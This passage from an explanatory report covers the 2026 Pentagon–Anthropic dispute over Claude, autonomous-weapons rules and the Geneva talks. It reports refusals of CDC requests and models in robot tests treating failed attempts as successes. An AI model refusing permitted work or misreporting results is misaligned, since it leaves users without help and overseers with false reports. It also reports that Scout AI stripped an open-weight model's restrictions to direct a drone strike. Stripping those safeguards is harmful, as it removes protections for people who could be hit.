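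The request was still pending in late November, and the FASCSA designation remains in force. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, and contractors can use it in work for other customers.

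### Could Anthropic stop Claude during an operation?

The Pentagon's case rests on the fear that Claude could fail when soldiers depend on it. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the evidence before Lin showed that once Anthropic delivers a model, the Pentagon or a contractor runs it, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. The government later dropped the claim about remote access and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train the next version to behave differently.

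The D.C. Circuit found this more convincing than Lin did. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon needs new versions because it can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each version through training. If Anthropic trains a model to refuse certain requests, the model could refuse them wherever it is used, including during an operation, without anyone at the company doing anything. A contract restriction can lead to a lawsuit, but it can't stop a program.

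There was some evidence for this concern. The majority cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). However, the CDC was using the commercial version, which has more restrictions than the national security version, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

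Michael gave two other examples. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander under attack could not reasonably wait for that call. In the second example, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop it.

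The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it, and Lin noted that the government never explained why such tests would miss a problem. The tests could still miss a rare problem. If a model answers 3,000 test requests without an improper refusal, its true rate of improper refusals could be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence, which would mean up to about 100 refusals in a day of 100,000 requests. This applies equally to other companies' models. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted.

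### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, hours after the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected two principles: a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". The second principle is weaker than Anthropic's corresponding restriction, although the two companies' terms sound similar.

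A person can be responsible for an attack without controlling it. Suppose an officer launches 50 drones into an area and lets their software choose what to hit. The officer is responsible for the decision to launch, and a court could hold the officer to account for it, even though nobody approved any of the targets. The principle of human responsibility doesn't require a person to see a target, have time to cancel the attack or understand how the software chooses. Commanders already answer under the law of war for attacks they order, so the principle by itself adds little to their duties.

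The contract language that OpenAI published is more specific. It bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The government can change those rules. If a new version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, required less human control, OpenAI's clause would require less too. Anthropic's restriction would have stayed the same until both sides agreed to change it.

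OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It provides its models through the cloud and does not allow them to be installed on drones or other equipment at the front. A drone that lost its radio link would also lose the model, so a jam-resistant autonomous weapon would be hard to build this way. But a cloud model could still pick targets from video and send their coordinates to drones before launch. Amodei, who runs a direct competitor that had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo that became public in March.

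Hegseth's "any lawful use" requirement applies to all the Pentagon's AI contracts, so it also covers Google and Elon Musk's xAI. xAI accepted it for classified work in February, before Anthropic's deadline. Under the requirement, a company can't use its contract to forbid a lawful use, including use in an autonomous weapon that Pentagon policy allows. The requirement doesn't oblige the company to build weapons.

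### From a spoken order to a drone strike

A language model could turn an officer's words into orders for machines, though it would be a poor choice for steering a drone through its last seconds of flight. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest, with $100 million in prizes, for software that turns spoken orders into commands for a drone swarm. OpenAI's part in one entry was limited to translating a commander's instructions into digital form, and did not include flying the drones or choosing targets.

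This makes the model a planner, so, as with Amazon's new Proteus, misunderstanding is a greater danger than delay. If an officer tells the swarm to attack "the vehicle by the bridge" and there are two bridges, the model has to prompt the officer to specify one or select one itself, and if it selects the wrong one, the drones may strike the wrong place. One safeguard is to show the officer the translated order on a map and wait for approval. This safeguard weakens as the swarm grows, because one person can't check hundreds of assignments in a few seconds.

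Scout AI, an American defence company, demonstrated an attack carried out through a chain of AI models in early 2026, WIRED reported in February. A person ordered the system to destroy a truck, identifying it by colour and position. A large language model interpreted the order and directed smaller language models on a ground vehicle and two drones. The vehicle carried the drones towards the target area and launched them. They found the truck, and one flew into it and exploded. The smaller models planned the machines' actions and passed commands to lower-level software that controlled the movements.

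The demonstration showed that language models can carry out an attack order, through to the explosion, without anyone steering. It couldn't show how often this would work, or how the system would handle jamming, decoys or roads full of similar trucks.

Scout AI's system also makes it less clear who chooses a target. A Ukrainian pilot using terminal guidance picks a particular object, but in Scout AI's demonstration a person supplied a description and software decided which object matched it. The difference hardly matters when there is only one truck in the area, but if there are five, the person has in effect chosen a category and the software chooses which truck to attack.

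Scout AI built the system on an open-weight model and removed the model's built-in restrictions. Anyone with a model's weights can do this, and the original developer may never find out. Contract terms such as Anthropic's can keep the best closed models out of weapons, but they don't stop a military contractor from using a somewhat weaker open one.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth wants a single organisation to bring such systems into use much faster. On September 30, 2026, he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, which is supposed to combine the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare for the command, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). It is named after the battle of 1415 in which English longbows beat French armour. In his memo on the project,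 Hegseth argues that cheap, precise weapons in very large numbers now threaten expensive ships, aircraft and vehicles, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the deadlines set by a November 30 memo. The team was to send the armed forces their instructions, including those on new careers in robotics, by December 4. It has until December 31 to confer with Congress about the command's purchasing powers, and until January 7, 2027, to send the president a nominee for commander. The command is due to start operating by October 1, 2027.

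Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy assets that cost more than the weapons used against them. The mission statement covers both remotely piloted and autonomous drones. It doesn't mention language models or how much control a person must have over each attack. The plan is good evidence that the Pentagon wants many more uncrewed machines soon, but not that it has decided to let frontier models choose their targets.

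The dates may also slip. The president can create the command without a new law but has to notify Congress, and the Senate has to confirm its commander, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

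On October 1 the Army ordered the creation of its own autonomous systems command. It wants to field several kinds of autonomous equipment, including artillery and missile systems, combat vehicles and machines that clear minefields, by fiscal year 2028.

### Who should judge whether a model is ready?

The Pentagon's supporters argue that elected leaders and the officers they appoint should decide how to use force. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". After the April ruling, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche likewise said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. A supplier doesn't have access to the military's intelligence and doesn't answer to voters. If every supplier added its own limits, officers would have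 to remember which program they could use for which attack.

Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic's argument is about whether its product works. A crane manufacturer knows how its product fails, which the buyer may not, and it can state a maximum load without taking over the building site.

The two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model classifies vehicles as military or civilian and is right 99% of the time for each kind. If a share *m* of the vehicles in an area is military, the share of its chosen targets that are really military is

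p(military, given that the model says so) = 0.99*m* / (0.99*m* + 0.01(1 − *m*))

On a battlefield where half the vehicles are military, 99% of the model's targets would be correct, but on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, half its targets would be civilian vehicles. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one place and disastrous in another, which supports the Pentagon's objection to a blanket ban. To judge the risk, though, a commander needs reliable error rates from tests as well as an estimate of *m*. The developer is well placed to measure the error rates, and the commander is better placed to estimate *m*.

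Anthropic's claim about reliability fitted the evidence in early 2026. In that year's robot tests, Claude and its competitors often misjudged distances, lost track of their position or treated failed attempts as successes. But these were not tests of weapons, and the models have improved quickly. A restriction based on the limits of "today's technology" requires new tests for each generation of models. Without them, it gradually becomes a moral objection to autonomous weapons, which Amodei says Anthropic does not have.

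Even if the Pentagon is right that suppliers shouldn't set military policy, it could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. Anthropic offered to help with the transition. The best argument for going further is that Claude was also in other contractors' products, so cancelling one agreement would not have removed it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. This argument justifies removing Claude from military systems, but not Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, for which Lin found no legal authority.

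Neither side has established how reliably Claude can choose targets. Amodei's statement gives no error rate, and when he published it, the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability.

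## Rules for autonomous weapons

A contract between the Pentagon and an AI company binds only those two parties, so broader limits on autonomous weapons have to come from national policy or international law. The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, but on November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules.

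### Three definitions and one drone

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a Department of Defense directive, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon counts as autonomous even if a person is watching and can override it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is one that the military intends to use only against targets an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model.

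The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It says the weapon's sensors trigger the strike when they detect something that fits a general target profile, so the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

The newest definition comes from a UN group of governmental experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. In a version by the group's chair that Sari (2026) quotes, a weapon and its "functionally integrated" components count as autonomous if together they can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. The latest wording is in paragraph 25 of the group's report. According to an automatic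 United Nations transcript, the chair explained in September 2026 that this wording covers what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Like the directive, the paragraph distinguishes between a formation that people have picked and a class of targets within which the weapon chooses.

Governments argued for a long time over whether to include the word "identify" in the definition of autonomous weapons. An earlier draft covered weapons that "select and engage" targets, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Requiring a weapon to identify targets as well would narrow the definition. If a person identified ten vehicles as military and software chose which to attack, a government could argue that the weapon wasn't autonomous because it hadn't identified anything. The chair later restored "identify" and added a subparagraph meant to prevent this narrowing,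 according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

Suppose a pilot in Ukraine marks a vehicle, a jammer cuts the link, and the drone continues to the vehicle by itself. Under the directive, this drone is semi-autonomous even after it loses the link, because the directive lists terminal guidance to an operator-selected target as an example of semi-autonomy. The other two definitions should give much the same result if the software can only follow the target the pilot marked. The three definitions differ when the software can do more than that.

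| What the drone's software can do | US directive | ICRC definition | UN expert text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the marked vehicle and nothing else | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Choose targets too, but the military intends to use it only on marked ones | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous in this attack | Autonomous |
| Switch to another vehicle by design if it loses the marked one | Autonomous | Autonomous once it switches | Autonomous |

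Lawyers could dispute some of these entries, especially those in the middle row. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon also contains the word "can", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on intended use, a test the UN chair expressly ruled out. The ICRC still supports the UN text, and in a working paper that August it called an earlier draft of the paragraph "workable and principled" (ICRC, 2026).

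The directive also counts some missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous. The crew's tactics must make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. Whether that works depends on the surroundings. If similar vehicles are scattered at random, with *d* of them per square kilometre, and the seeker covers an area *A*, then

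p(at least one other vehicle in view) = 1 − e^(−*dA*)

For a seeker that covers 0.1 square kilometres, the chance is about 1% in a desert with one such vehicle per ten square kilometres, but 39% in an area with five per square kilometre. The same missile may well end up selecting between vehicles in the denser area.

Target selection may also happen far from the weapon, for example when software at a headquarters sends coordinates to simple drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the *kill chain*, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The UN phrase "functionally integrated" may already cover this case, since it doesn't require all the components to be in one machine.

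### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike, though many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. If the directive required approval for every strike, its review of autonomous weapons would be pointless, because no weapon that met the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon could pass.

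The directive does require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise this judgment before launch, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, and then leave the rest to software. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both versions of the directive for leaving the phrase undefined. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond and a drone over a town may have an hour. But without a definition, an outsider can hardly show that a particular weapon involves too little human judgment. The United States has also made the phrase a centrepiece of its position at the UN, according to CNAS (2023).

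Campaigners prefer *meaningful human control*. This term has no agreed definition either, but it usually means that a person understands the weapon, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, and can intervene in time. The Ukrainian pilot meets all three conditions when marking the vehicle, but can no longer intervene once the link breaks. How much this matters depends on how long the drone then flies alone. The draft that the UN experts discussed in March 2026 combined the two ideas as "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint.

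Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research must also agree to the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition to the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that operators can understand it and switch it off.

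Semi-autonomous weapons, such as an ordinary drone with terminal guidance, don't need this review. The directive also exempts some non-lethal weapons, as well as supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request new instructions. A drone without a communications link can't request them, so it would have to stop. The directive sets no maximum error rate, but it requires the level of unintended attacks to be "acceptable" and adds that this doesn't mean removing all risk by never attacking.

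On paper, the directive deals with updates better than a single inspection would. It requires new tests when software changes after a weapon enters service, to make sure that safety features still work. If a new algorithm or set of targets takes the weapon substantially outside what the officials approved, the weapon needs another senior review.

It is hard to tell how well the Pentagon follows these rules. In 2023 officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that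 four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a separate memo, so these answers don't prove that anyone broke the directive. But the directive requires a monitoring plan before an autonomous weapon enters service, and a project whose staff don't know of one isn't ready for that step.

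### Changes in 2026

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 version. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned about a rushed rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

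The Pentagon had already revised its guidance on choosing targets in April. In the revision, the Pentagon expects future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, which the Pentagon could change without violating the directive.

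Congress may put some of the requirements into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would require the review process by law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting a policy. The bill also explains "appropriate levels of human judgment" in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. If a drone lost its link, its operator could not supervise, stop or control it for the rest of its flight, so the bill's effect on such drones would depend largely on how the Pentagon interpreted these conditions.

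A bill approved by a U.S. Senate panel would ban autonomous decisions to launch nuclear weapons and create a register of failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill otherwise largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the military to "maximize uses" of them. The Pentagon office that would have to check the weapons' reliability faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

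### The agreement in Geneva

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. The UN General Assembly decides by vote. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, as Human Rights Watch (2025) reported. A later General Assembly resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, called on CCW members to finish the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations", but the Assembly can't force them to start negotiating.

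The experts' task was to write the elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. They finished in the early hours of September 5, 2026, and adopted their report by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". By then more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to a briefing by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026).

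The CCW's review conference began on November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States then proposed spending five years on nonbinding guidelines. Delegates announced a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 21.

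The compromise gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said delegates settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts must now produce an instrument instead of a list of its possible elements.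 But the United States and Russia can still block a binding text in 2028.

### A treaty, existing law or a code

Supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. ICRC (2026) recommends banning those that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can predict. It would limit the others to attacking *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks and missile launchers, which are military wherever they are.

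Limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, should reduce the mistakes that even an accurate classifier makes on a road where most vehicles are civilian. Few civilian objects look like a tank, whereas a van full of ammunition is a lawful target only because of its load, which a camera may not show.

The ICRC's moral argument doesn't depend on error rates. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds calls leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm a "moral red line" that better technology wouldn't remove. Opponents can reply that if software made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. They can also object that a treaty would restrict only the countries that obey it, which could be disastrous for a country under attack. This objection is weaker against a partial ban. Ukraine's pilots could keep using terminal guidance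 that only follows a marked vehicle, although drones with an unused ability to choose targets might fall under the rules.

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon and makes commanders responsible for the attacks they order. National reviews can examine an actual weapon, while a treaty based on the drones of 2026 might soon be out of date. Türkiye took a similar view in September, saying that the experts' text created no new obligations and didn't require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

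This approach is weak because each government judges its own weapons in private. Other countries can't tell a thorough review from a superficial one, and the Pentagon won't even say which weapons it has reviewed. Responsibility can also be hard to assign. If a weapon unexpectedly attacks a bus, the commander can say the error was unforeseeable, and a court can't punish the software. A treaty banning unpredictable weapons would make the decision to use one itself an offence.

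A nonbinding code has the best chance of including the largest arms producers. Governments could revise it quickly, and it could cover practical matters such as how to test a weapon or report an accident. But a country can ignore it when following the rules would put it at a disadvantage, for example when jamming has made its remotely piloted drones useless. The proposed five years also seem hard to justify. The experts adopted a set of elements by consensus in September, so governments already have much of the text for a code.

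Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, without the countries that object. Governments did this for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it would not bind some of the main developers of autonomous weapons.

### Checking a weapon that software can change

Inspectors can count missile launchers because they are large and take a long time to build. A drone that follows a marked vehicle and one that chooses its own target may have the same camera, computer and motors, and differ only in their software. Suppose that 1% of a large drone fleet carries forbidden software. If inspectors can read the software on 300 randomly chosen drones, then

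p(finding at least one) = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This result holds only for the day of the inspection, because the owner could install the forbidden software on every drone in the fleet the next day.

Inspectors would also need to know what the software does. Türkiye opposes any reading of the experts' report that would require countries to share source code or training data. A partial solution is a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the installed program, which changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could compare it with the fingerprint of an approved version without reading the code. But someone they trust would first have to test that version, and a fingerprint can't prevent a later update.

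Records of each attack may be more useful. The link still works when a pilot marks a target, so the control station can store the image, the time and the pilot's command. After a disputed strike, a government could show this record to investigators as evidence that a person chose the target. Secure time stamps would make it harder to fake a record afterwards. A government could still refuse to show its records, so they would mainly help countries that want to prove they followed the rules.

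A treaty can be useful even if verification is poor. CCW members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without setting up inspections. That ban is only a modest precedent, though, because armies had much less to lose by giving up those lasers than they would by giving up drones that can operate despite jamming.

Captured weapons can provide evidence governments have not agreed to share. The Russian V2U drones from late 2025 had no modem, so nobody could have chosen their targets during flight. But if a captured drone has a working modem, examiners know only that an operator could have chosen the target, not whether one did.
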